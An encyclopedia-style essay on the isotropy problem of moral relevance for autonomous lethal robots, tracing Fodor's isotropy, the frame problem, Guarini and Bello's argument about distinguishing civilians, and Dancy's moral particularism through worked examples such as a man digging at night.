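# The isotropy problem of moral relevance in autonomous lethal robots

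## Isotropy, the frame problem and the rules for using lethal force

The isotropy problem of moral relevance is a difficulty in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose conduct meets moral standards. Almost any fact can turn out to matter when judging whether it is permissible to kill a particular person, so nobody can list all the relevant facts beforehand. Human soldiers cope with this, imperfectly, by noticing relevant facts as they arise, and a machine doing a soldier's work would need some way to do the same. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello raised the problem in 2012 for armed robots sent among civilians. They borrowed the word "isotropy" from the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor, who had used it for a feature of scientific reasoning.

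### The rules and their terms

An autonomous lethal robot is a machine that, once people have activated and deployed it, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. One example is a munition that circles over an area until it detects something matching a stored target profile, then dives on it. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires over a radio link does not qualify, even if software flies it.

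Anyone who uses an autonomous lethal robot in war must obey international humanitarian law, which governs how people may fight. Its central rule, distinction, allows attackers to target combatants and military objects but not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, also forbids attacks on a fighter who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapable of self-defence because of wounds or sickness. The fighter loses this protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape.

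Cameras measure light and microphones measure pressure, but no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian, whether harm is excessive or what a person intends. An image of a man with a rifle does little to settle the question of distinction in a district where shepherds carry rifles and fighters wear no uniform. A covered truck looks much the same whether it is taking shells to a gun or flour to a bakery. Proportionality compares lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage depends on a commander's plan, which is not visible in the scene. People express surrender with a white cloth, by raising their hands or by throwing down a weapon, but a man with two broken arms has to find another way, and a person lying still behind a wall may be unconscious or taking aim.

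Designers of ethical software have tended to assume that the robot already has the morally relevant facts. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs, then a researcher at Tufts University, surveyed several proposals for machine moral reasoning, some built on formal logic and some on trained networks. He observed that all of them took for granted that the robot already had the answer to questions like "is that soldier surrendering?" Even a robot that reasons perfectly about morality will kill wrongfully if its inputs are wrong.

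Better perception would narrow that gap, and perception is improving. But a white-flag detector only looks for something that somebody has already thought to check. Relevance detection is the separate problem of picking out, from everything an agent perceives or knows, the facts that bear on the decision at hand. Fodor's work explains why this might be hard in principle.

### Isotropic and Quinean reasoning

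In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor divided the mind into modules and central systems. He argued that perception and language are the work of modules, which use a restricted store of information whatever else the person knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal, because that knowledge does not reach the visual system. Fodor contrasted these "encapsulated" modules with central systems, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes as higher-level systems that form beliefs and make decisions. A central system can draw on anything the person knows. Philosophers dispute exactly where the line between the two falls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* cites Peter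 Carruthers among later theorists who find modules well beyond perception and language.

Psychologists can say little about how central systems work, so Fodor approached them through science, where people form their beliefs in public and leave a record. He thought scientific confirmation had two properties that ordinary belief probably shared.

Reasoning is isotropic when any fact may turn out to bear on the conclusion. Fodor's example was that botany might in principle constrain astronomy, if anyone could find the connection. Tree rings have since provided one. In 2012 the Japanese physicist Fusa Miyake and her colleagues reported that the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, jumped between 774 and 775 in the annual rings of old cedars. Carbon-14 forms when energetic particles strike the upper atmosphere, and trees take it in as they grow. Most researchers now attribute the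 jump to a burst of particles from the Sun, much larger than any that instruments have recorded. An astronomer in 1900 listing facts relevant to the Sun's behaviour would have had no reason to include cedar wood, because the link depends on an isotope that nobody discovered until 1940.

Isotropy means that no fact can be permanently dismissed as irrelevant in advance on the basis of its subject, because whether it matters depends on what else is true. At any given moment, nearly all facts are still irrelevant to nearly all questions.

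Fodor named the other property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It means that the support for a belief depends on features of the whole body of beliefs. For example, when two hypotheses fit all the same observations, scientists may prefer the one that leaves their total theory simpler or overturns less of what they already accept.

The two properties are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the other. If a detective considers any clue from any source but scores each one separately and adds up the points, her reasoning is isotropic but not Quinean. A program that holds exactly twenty propositions, can never take in another, and rates each by how well all twenty fit together is Quinean within that small set but not isotropic. The problem for armed robots depends only on isotropy, so it would remain even if Fodor were wrong about the rest.

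### The frame problem in logic

Isotropy is a property of a kind of reasoning. The frame problem is the difficulty of building a machine that reasons that way in a limited time. The term "frame problem" originally referred to something much narrower.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes, two founders of logic-based artificial intelligence, set out the situation calculus, a logical notation for describing how actions change the world. Describing the changes was manageable, but they also had to state what stayed the same. For example, to prove that one person could look up another's number and telephone him, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory.

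A smaller case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows the mechanism. Give a program two rules:

- after an object is painted a colour, it has that colour;
- after an object is moved to a place, it is in that place.

Suppose a program paints a red object in a house blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. The program can prove only that the object is in the garden, because its rules for painting and moving do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms. Even a simple robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000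 axioms.

The programmer instead wants one general default, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of change. Classical logic cannot express this default because a new premise can never withdraw a conclusion, whereas a default must give way to exceptions, such as when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which further information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The Yale shooting problem, a well-known test case from 1987, exposed a difficulty with this approach. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A naive default logic gives no reason to prefer the expected story, in which the victim dies, to one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives, because the second story contains no more changes than the first. Logicians overcame this difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia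 of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved.

### The frame problem as a problem of relevance

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant to a decision without examining everything it knows. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how systems without magic think and act in ways that are sensitive to relevance, when relevance changes with context. The best-known account is the fable about three robots that opens Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

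The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon, works out that pulling the wagon will bring the battery out, and pulls it. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb, so it removes both from the room.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of an action before acting. In the same position, R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while the robot is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn.

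The third model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and disregards the irrelevant ones. The designers find it sitting outside the room, apparently doing nothing. It is still checking thousands of implications, finding each one irrelevant and adding it to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

R2D1's failure is more instructive because the repair looked so reasonable. The robot had to examine each consequence before labelling it irrelevant, and this took too long. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen portion, selected without going through everything.

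More knowledge does not solve this problem. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has perfect information about the effects of its actions, including their probabilities. This information includes the facts that there will almost certainly be no live elephants in the room and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. Only the second fact matters, but it is stored among countless others that are just as true. Fast retrieval does not solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only if someone has already thought to search for that combination.

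Designers could write rules for what is relevant to what in a small, closed world. Elsewhere, they would also need rules for when each rule applies, because relevance depends on context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters to tea-making that the cup is now free to fill, and to cleaning that the shelf underneath is now bare. The robot must therefore first recognise which context it is in, but it can do so only by using features that are themselves relevant, and it would have to identify those too. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, saw a regress here. Fodor's isotropy makes the problem worse because it means the list of candidate features cannot be short.

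Not everyone agrees that the wide problem should be called a frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections to computational models of mind only superficially related to the puzzle in the situation calculus. The history gives him some support, because logicians solved their problem without solving the philosophers' one. But this is more a reason to question the shared name than to doubt the wide problem itself.

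A more substantial reply is that people miss things too. Novice chess players overlook consequences they have all the information to foresee, and a robot that sometimes stopped thinking too early would be making the same kind of mistake. This reply has some force for weapons, because the law does not require soldiers to be infallible. Fodor answered that pointing to human limits does not explain where to set the machine's limits. Somebody still has to decide which facts the robot may leave unexamined, which is the original problem. Much of the argument also assumes a system that stores its knowledge as sentences, as the robots of the 1980s did, and it is disputed whether the argument applies to systems that learn from examples.

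### From consequences to permissions

Dennett's robots only had to keep a battery. Briggs transferred the problem to a robot with a moral rule, and he made the rule as simple as he could. The robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But when the operator steers it into position with simple movement commands and then orders it to go straight, it knocks the tower down. A programmer can add the missing inference, but that would not cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples into it.

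Those are all facts about physical consequences. Later in the story, the operator instead lies about ownership, claiming that the owner of the red tower gave it to him just before the experiment. If he had been telling the truth, the rule would have allowed the robot to knock the tower down because of a conversation that took place out of range of its sensors and didn't move any of the cans.

Even a one-clause rule about soda cans depends on facts that its author did not mention and could not have listed. The rules for lethal force have more clauses, and their terms are much harder to apply than "belongs to". A ceasefire agreed an hour ago in another country can make a shot unlawful without changing anything in the camera's view. Fodor's claim about belief, applied to killing, is that any fact may bear on whether a particular killing is permissible.

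## Guarini and Bello's argument about robots among civilians

Guarini and Bello came to isotropy by asking what changes when an army moves its robots from a battlefield that holds only soldiers into a town. Their chapter, *Robotic Warfare: Some Challenges in Moving from Noncivilian to Civilian Theaters*, appeared in 2012 in *Robot Ethics*, a collection from MIT Press. They placed theatres, or areas of military operations, on a spectrum with combatants at one end and noncombatants at the other. Towards the noncombatant end, somebody has to distinguish the fighters from everyone else.

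### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Where everyone present is a combatant, a robot does not have to work out who is one.
2. Where civilians are present it does, and this often requires it to attribute mental states, such as intentions, to people.
3. Evidence of what a person intends can come from anywhere, so nobody can list it in advance.
4. A robot among civilians therefore often needs open-ended relevance detection, over a range of facts that no designer has fixed.
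5. Robots cannot yet do this.

Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) reports that Guarini and Bello warned against optimism about what robots could offer among noncombatants "until much more progress is made". Wood defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they are inherently unlawful, and he thinks Guarini and Bello's argument rests on a mistake. He points out that many critics of these weapons have used the argument, but that Guarini and Bello themselves did not claim that such weapons could never satisfy the law.

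Guarini and Bello also hedge their claim about intentions, writing that telling combatants from noncombatants will "often" require attributing mental states. One fighter whom a robot could identify by his uniform is therefore not a counterexample. The argument requires only that many people in a town are hard to classify without some idea of what they intend.

### The mother and the toy guns

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively and released a 50-page report in support, *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* relies on Guarini and Bello for the claim that identifying combatants often means attributing intentions, and for the suggestion that a system without emotions lacks one way of doing this.

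A frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and yells at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, and hold fire. A fully autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and attack.

The case is weaker evidence for isotropy than it looks. Once somebody has described the scene, a programmer can put the facts that settle it into a checklist: the two people holding guns are children about a metre tall, the guns are plastic, and the woman is running at the children, not at the robot. A robot with that checklist would hold fire. The difficulty appears when the scene varies. One of the guns might be a real pistol that the boy found in his uncle's car, and his mother might be screaming because of it, or she might be running from a dog. The checklist may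 not cover these versions, although a soldier would probably cope with them without having been briefed on them.

Human Rights Watch also drew a much stronger conclusion than Guarini and Bello did. It held that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards, and that no technological fix could give them the understanding of people needed to interpret such cues. The toy-gun case cannot support that conclusion, because one weapon's failure is not evidence that every possible weapon would fail.

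The example also compares the weapon with a soldier who judges well. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent critic of armed robots, recounts a case of human error that the journalist Seymour Hersh reported. CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and launched a missile. It killed three people, who were later reported to be local men scavenging for scrap metal.

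### Sharkey's argument about discrimination

That case comes from Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the chapter just before Guarini and Bello's in the same book. Sharkey argued that no robot could discriminate between combatants and innocents, and his argument only partly overlaps with theirs.

Sharkey first pointed out that a computer can carry out any procedure that somebody can write in a programming language, so the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" would work if a programmer could define "civilian" precisely. The law gives little help. The First Additional Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter, and under it a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Sharkey also argued that cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers might establish that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. He noted that British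 teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

Finally, he argued that against insurgents even good sensors would not help. Knowing whom to kill would depend on awareness of the situation and a "theory of mind", the ability to understand other people's intentions and predict their likely actions. Guarini and Bello make the same point.

A missing definition or a poor camera is less of an objection than it was in 2012. Engineers now train software to recognise many things that nobody has defined, and Wood maintains that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier can. Better cameras do not remove the need to understand intentions, since a sharper picture of a man with a spade does not show why he is digging. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, likewise discusses the challenges of machine perception separately from the role of context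 and reasoning in applying the rules of war.

### When everyone present is a combatant

Sharkey and Wood disagree about most things, but both accept that identification is fairly simple where fighters are easy to recognise. Sharkey allowed that in a conventional war with clearly marked uniforms, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment. Wood adds that much of the fighting between states targets equipment. A weapon sent against tanks can recognise them largely by matching a radar, heat or sound signature.

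The BLU-108, one of Sharkey's own examples, shows how much the setting matters in identifying lawful targets. This American submunition descends by parachute and releases four warheads, each with an infrared sensor that detects hot objects, such as vehicles, and a laser that measures their profile. In a column of tanks, almost anything hot and of the right height is a lawful target, but Sharkey observed that the same warheads would destroy buses, cars and trolleys if used over a town.

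But knowing that everyone in a trench is a combatant does not settle whom a robot may kill there. Some will be wounded, unconscious or trying to give up, and others may be medics or chaplains, whom the law protects although they belong to the armed forces. Wood answers that the law prohibits attacking people who "should be recognized" as out of action, and that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before shooting him, but a pilot making repeated passes over the same trench cannot, so the law does not require him to.

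This answer works for a missile, but less well for a robot in the trench whose microphones record the screaming. Such a robot has the information in roughly the way that Dennett's R1 had the bomb's position, which was in its memory but went unused. It would be odd to excuse an attack because the attacker's own machine had collected the decisive evidence and failed to use it, and Wood does not excuse it. He says that the limits of a technology excuse nobody, and that commanders should take them as showing where they may and may not use it. Still, a robot fighting at close quarters has to work out the relevance of some information even when there are no civilians for miles, so Guarini and Bello's contrast between the two ends of the spectrum is a difference of degree.

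### Acts or intentions

Wood mainly objects to the claim about mental states. A fighter who wants to surrender must make that clear, so the other side does not have to guess what he is thinking. Even pilots can do this, by waggling their wings, and ships' crews can lower their flags. Recognised gestures of surrender also come with conduct that removes the threat, so a man who waves a white flag and keeps shooting gains no automatic protection. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and he cites claims that some South Korean defence systems have long done so.

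A defender of robots could extend this reply from surrender to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets out to explain what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, the conduct for which civilians lose their protection. People take part through visible actions. A villager who fires at an army patrol has taken part, whatever he privately thinks of the war. A robot has no life to lose by waiting, so its designers could have it hold fire until somebody shoots. The presumption that people whose status is in doubt are civilians supports the same policy.

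This seems right for the villager who fires at the patrol, because no one has to know much about his mind. But Wood's argument about surrender concerns wars in which fighters wear distinctive dress, and Guarini and Bello were worried about places where they do not. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, considers distinction "exponentially more difficult" where an entire enemy force deliberately blends into the population. The ICRC (2006) described people who act as "farmers by day and fighters by night", and observed that peaceful civilians are then more likely to be attacked by mistake.

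Among civilians, a man digging beside a road at dusk may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. A woman who makes a phone call as a convoy passes may be reporting its position or telling her husband she will be late. The movements are the same in each case, and only the purpose differs. Even pointing an object at someone can mislead. Sharkey imagined a little girl "being blown away" because she had pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some.

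A robot that waits for gunfire before acting gets these cases right, and waiting may well be its best policy. But it would also fail to stop a man who really is burying a bomb, which would make it a poor replacement for a sentry. Gunfire can also be ambiguous, because wedding guests fire into the air and shopkeepers fire at looters. Acts are enough in the clearest cases, and a robot that can wait could respond only to those. If a robot has to act before the shooting starts, "often" seems a fair description of how frequently it would need to judge intentions.

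### How open the evidence is

Sharkey wrote that there are "an infinite number of circumstances" in which lethal force is inappropriate. Later in the chapter he said, more carefully, that the number of possible moral problems among civilians could be infinite or at least extremely large. Neither statement establishes isotropy. There are infinitely many even whole numbers, but anyone can recognise one from its last digit. Similarly, if a short, fixed list of features settled every case in a war, a robot could handle infinitely many cases by checking that list. The argument works only if different cases depend on different kinds of fact.

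Sharkey's examples support this better than his large numbers do. He mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, where it matters whether a rifle is loaded and who gave the order. He also mentions insurgents burying their dead, where the right decision depends on the purpose of the gathering, and knowing the local funeral customs might help. The burial is an awkward example for an argument about identification, because a robot could correctly identify every man at the graveside as an insurgent and still, in Sharkey's view, be wrong to fire.

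The man with the spade is a more ordinary case. To judge what he is doing, it would help to know whether it rained last night, whether the ditch is blocked, whose field it drains and whether his neighbours have stopped using the road. Nobody would list rainfall as a sign of hostile intent, and it matters here only because of the ditch.

Lawyers offer some support for this. The ICRC developed its guidance on direct participation through expert consultation from 2003 to 2008. The guidance contains many examples, but the ICRC cautioned that they only illustrate the principles and cannot replace a careful assessment of the circumstances at the time and place. This is mild evidence, because lawyers attach such cautions to most things they write. But a complete list of signs would have been very useful to armies, and the experts did not offer one.

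A defender of robots can grant all of this and deny that it matters much, because a robot can miss some relevant facts and still be right at least as often as the soldier it replaces. Soldiers also judge from a few cues, in a hurry. In the abstract of *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), Arkin, a roboticist who thinks such machines might reduce civilian deaths, leaves open how far robots could obey the law as well as soldiers do without reproducing the full moral faculties of human beings. If twenty fixed cues picked out fighters more accurately than exhausted young soldiers do, the possibility that a twenty-first cue might occasionally matter would be a poor reason to prefer the soldiers.

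This seems to be the best reply to Guarini and Bello, but its success depends on whether the cues keep working. The accuracy of a fixed list is an average over the places and times in which somebody measured it. In war, the enemy wants the list to fail and can learn what is on it by watching what the robot shoots at. Sharkey asks what would happen if the enemy placed weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick a robot into killing civilians. Briggs found the same weakness in his soda-can robot. After its designers had made it proof against a lie about the tower's colour, the operator lied about who owned the tower. Insurgents deceive soldiers too, but a soldier who has heard about the school roof can be suspicious of the next odd thing he sees, even if it has nothing to do with roofs, while a robot with a fixed list has to wait for somebody to revise it.

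### The machines of 2012, or any machine

Guarini and Bello's phrase "until much more progress is made" suggests that their argument is about the limits of current robots rather than of machines in principle. Briggs, who cites their chapter on the need to judge intentions in counter-insurgency, thought that nothing in principle prevented a solution, although it might lie far in the future. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, classify the worry as technical. They were looking for objections that would hold even against a robot that made no mistakes. They set this one aside because armies might avoid it in the near future by limiting where the weapons operate, and better artificial intelligence might eventually remove it.

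Other critics have sounded less patient. Sharkey told Scientific American that he could see "no way" for autonomous robots to tell combatants from noncombatants, but this is one expert's expectation, not a proof. In his chapter he also quotes Major Daniel Davis, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, who in 2007 called it "delusional" to suggest that technology permitting algorithms to make life-and-death decisions could exist within twelve years or so. One reason Davis gave was that a machine "cannot sense something is wrong" and act without orders. This describes well what relevance detection would have to provide, and he may have been right about the machines he knew.

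Soldiers notice morally relevant facts such as the blocked ditch, at least some of the time, and they do so with brains, which are finite physical systems. Some physical mechanism can therefore do it, and any argument that a computer cannot must account for this. A sceptic can answer that the mechanism may not be a computation, and Fodor himself doubted that the computational theories of his day could explain isotropic reasoning. But even if those theories could not explain it, that would not show that it is impossible for a computer, and Guarini and Bello's conclusion does not require it to be impossible.

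The conclusion depends on what counts as progress. A weapon that recognises a thousand gestures will make fewer mistakes than one that recognises ten, but it may be no better at identifying a fact that its designers did not list. A more relevant test would use scenes in which the right decision depends on something the designers had not considered, such as last night's rain, and would measure how often the machine took it into account.

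## How any fact can become morally relevant

A fact has evidential relevance if it indicates something else that matters, and reason-giving relevance if it counts morally for or against an act in its own right. Last night's rain has only evidential relevance in the case of the man with the spade, since a soldier who could see that his ditch was blocked would not need to consider the rain. A fighter's surrender has reason-giving relevance because it counts against shooting him, whatever else it may indicate. A raised white cloth has evidential relevance as a sign of surrender.

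Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the facts that give moral reasons form a short list. The answer matters less to the isotropy problem than one might expect, because even if the list is short, there is no fixed limit on which other facts can be evidence for the ones on it.

### A man digging at night

This case and its numbers are invented. At two in the morning, a patrol on a hillside sees a man digging beside a road. Insurgents have buried three bombs along the road this month, and a convoy will use it before dawn. The lieutenant watches through a night sight as the man lowers something flat and metallic into the hole. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he is laying a bomb. Suppose that chance is high enough for her to fire, since a man laying a bomb is taking a direct part in the fighting.

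Her interpreter then tells her about the irrigation schedule. Farmers in the valley take turns drawing water from a canal, each on one night in ten, and tonight is the turn of the field beside the road. To let the water in, a farmer digs through an earth bank and drops a steel plate across the channel. Suppose that a farmer digging there at night is on his turn nine times out of ten, while a bomber who ignores the schedule would be there on such a night only one time in ten. Tonight is therefore nine times as likely to be the field's turn if the man is a farmer than if he is a bomber, and the odds that he is laying a bomb fall from 9:1 to even. Because his status is in doubt, she must presume that he is a civilian and hold her fire.

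The schedule has only evidential relevance. Nobody thinks it is worse to kill a man on the night his field is watered, and if the lieutenant could see a detonator, the schedule would no longer matter. Its value as evidence also depends on other facts. If the insurgents have a copy and choose nights when a man with a spade will attract no notice, a bomber is as likely as a farmer to come on a night when the field is due for water, so the schedule is no longer evidence either way and the odds return to nine to one.

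Next she learns that there was a funeral in the village that day. If the villagers bury their dead along this road, the man may be finishing a grave, which is another reason to hold fire. But if a shell from the lieutenant's army killed the person they buried, a grieving brother has a new motive for laying a bomb. The funeral can therefore make it more or less likely that the man is laying a bomb, depending on who died and how.

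A funeral can also have reason-giving relevance. Suppose the lieutenant recognises the digger as an insurgent commander, whom the law allows her to attack even when he is not fighting, and sees that he is burying his son. She already knows who he is and what he is doing, so she doesn't need the burial as evidence. Many people would still think it counts against shooting him there and then, as Sharkey did about insurgents at a graveside. It is less clear whether this reason is strong enough, because the commander may kill some of her soldiers tomorrow.

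In the case of the unidentified man, the odds start even. The lieutenant hears that the army has imposed a curfew from nine o'clock. Most farmers would rather lose a night's water than risk being shot, so a man who defies a curfew probably has a stronger motive than irrigation. This is evidence for a bomb, and it might be enough for her to fire. Then the interpreter adds that the loudspeaker van announced the curfew only in the national language, which the man does not speak. If he never knew about the curfew, he did not defy it, and his being outdoors is no more evidence of a bomb than it was before. The odds return to even, and she must hold fire.

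The language of the announcement also matters morally. An army that gives an order people cannot understand has not given them fair warning, and it cannot reasonably blame them for disobeying. Breaking a curfew would never justify killing the man, but it might justify arresting him if he had understood the announcement. The view through the night sight stayed the same each time the verdict changed.

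### Reasons that depend on their surroundings

The language of the announcement mattered because it stopped the curfew from counting as a reason to arrest the man. It was not itself a reason to arrest him or to leave him alone. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy built a theory around such effects. According to his holism about reasons, a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against the act. Atomists hold that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason on the same side in every case.

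Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for a woman who knows she has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The illegality of an act usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for somebody protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy sees no reason to expect moral reasons to behave differently from other reasons.

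*Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) recounts some of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen. Causing pain normally counts against an act, but Dancy thinks it did not count against extracting a sea urchin's spine from his daughter's heel when no painless method was available. The second example is less convincing, because Dancy accepts that a painless method would have been preferable. The obvious explanation is that the pain did count but the benefit outweighed it.

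Pleasure is a better example of a feature whose moral effect can reverse. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, points out that pleasure is often good but makes things worse when it comes from observing someone else's pain. If a guard enjoys beating a prisoner, few people would treat his enjoyment as a small benefit that partly offsets the prisoner's injuries.

Dancy accounts for such cases by distinguishing several roles a fact can play. A favourer counts in favour of an act. An enabler is a condition that must hold for the favourer to count, a disabler stops it from counting, and an intensifier makes it count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates these roles with a funny remark. The humour favours making the remark, and an appreciative audience enables this reason. The remark's offensiveness may disable the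 reason, and an unduly sombre mood may intensify it.

An enabler allows another fact to be a reason without being a reason itself, though the two are easily confused. For example, a promise favours doing what one promised, provided that nobody extracted it by threats. The absence of threats does not itself favour doing anything, so someone who repays a loan because she promised to would find it odd to give that absence as a further reason.

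Disabling a reason is also different from outweighing it. A man who misses a promised lunch because he stopped to help a car crash victim owes his friend an apology, which suggests that the promise still counted. If he breaks a promise that a robber forced out of him, he owes the robber nothing. Other cases are harder to classify. *Problems for hard moral particularism* (Cecchini, 2020) describes someone who promises to pick up a friend, then discovers that the friend is plotting a terrorist attack. A particularist would say that the promise no longer counts, while Cecchini's pluralist says that it counts but the duty to save lives overrides it. Both accounts require the driver to notice the plot.

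Holism does not by itself make moral reasoning isotropic. A moral code could recognise only promises and threats, and count every promise unless it was extracted by a threat. The code would be holistic, because a promise could count in one case and not in another, but a robot could apply it by checking only whether there was a promise and whether a threat had extracted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, have used this kind of argument against Dancy. Generalists can accept that reasons vary with context and still hold that a finite set of principles describes the variation. On one interpretation, Kant took this view of happiness, which he thought counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing.

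Dancy's position, moral particularism, is that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. This can seem to make pain no more morally significant than the colour of someone's shoelaces, since either might matter in one case and not in another. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (Hicks 2014) answers an objection of this sort from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, that particularism "flattens the moral landscape". Dancy can also say that pain is bad by default, so we need an explanation when it is not bad, whereas with shoelaces we need one when they do matter. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) discusses a possible compromise, "weak particularism", on which only some features vary in whether they count for or against an action.

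### A short list of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought the basic moral reasons were few and constant. He listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each is a contributory standard, a moral rule that specifies which way a feature counts but doesn't settle the overall verdict. Breaking a promise always counts against an act, but the act may still be right because it saves a life. Ross did not think any exceptionless principle could settle what to do when these duties conflict, so applying even this short list requires judgement.

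Even a short list of basic duties can make any feature of the world morally relevant. Ross distinguished the underived duties on his list from duties that derive from them in particular circumstances. Dancy's example is a duty to go to London to see his son Hugh, which derives from the duty to keep promises. People can promise almost anything, so a fixed list of basic duties can produce an open-ended range of derived ones. If an army promises not to fire on anyone wearing a green armband, the armband's colour becomes a reason not to shoot, although Ross's list does not mention colours.

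Dancy doubts that it is closed even there. Suppose someone has promised not to keep her next three promises. It is far from obvious that each of those three still counts in the usual way. Dancy also asks how anyone could discover that a feature always counts in the same direction. Ross answered that people see it count in one case and then immediately grasp that it must count everywhere. One might support this by saying that a feature counts in a case if it would decide the matter were it the only relevant feature, but any feature would pass that test. Removing the word "relevant" makes the test incoherent, because no act could be kind and have no other features. Dancy compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the field.

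This is a good objection to one way of establishing that Ross's duties are constant, but it does not show that they vary. Marrone (2021), in *A particularistic moral mind*, argues for principles on different grounds, claiming that Dancy cannot explain why moral behaviour is regular or how it stabilises social cooperation. Villagers who live beside a patrolled road need such regularity to know which actions will get them shot.

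### Learning the word "wrong"

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularism by asking how anyone could learn a moral concept. The paper begins with a person who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that the act was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. New information reverses her verdict twice, much as it did the lieutenant's, although her case involves only promises and lives.

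Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith in order to resist it. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new acts. The best explanation, they argue, is that wrong acts have something non-moral in common, which learners have picked up. If so, a pattern connects the non-moral facts with the moral verdict, even if nobody can state it.

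The pattern need not be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein argued that games have only overlapping resemblances in common. One pair of games might share one property, another pair a second and another pair a third, with no property shared by all of them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games still share the disjunctive property of having the first, the second or the third property. Wrong acts might also share a disjunctive property.

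Tsu borrows Jay Garfield's objection that if people with limited minds learn the pattern, it should be short and clear, and somebody should have been able to write it down. Nobody has produced a convincing description of the pattern even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often follow patterns they cannot describe, but Tsu thinks they must then explain how anyone learns such a complicated pattern. He also draws on prototype theory, which holds that people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples.

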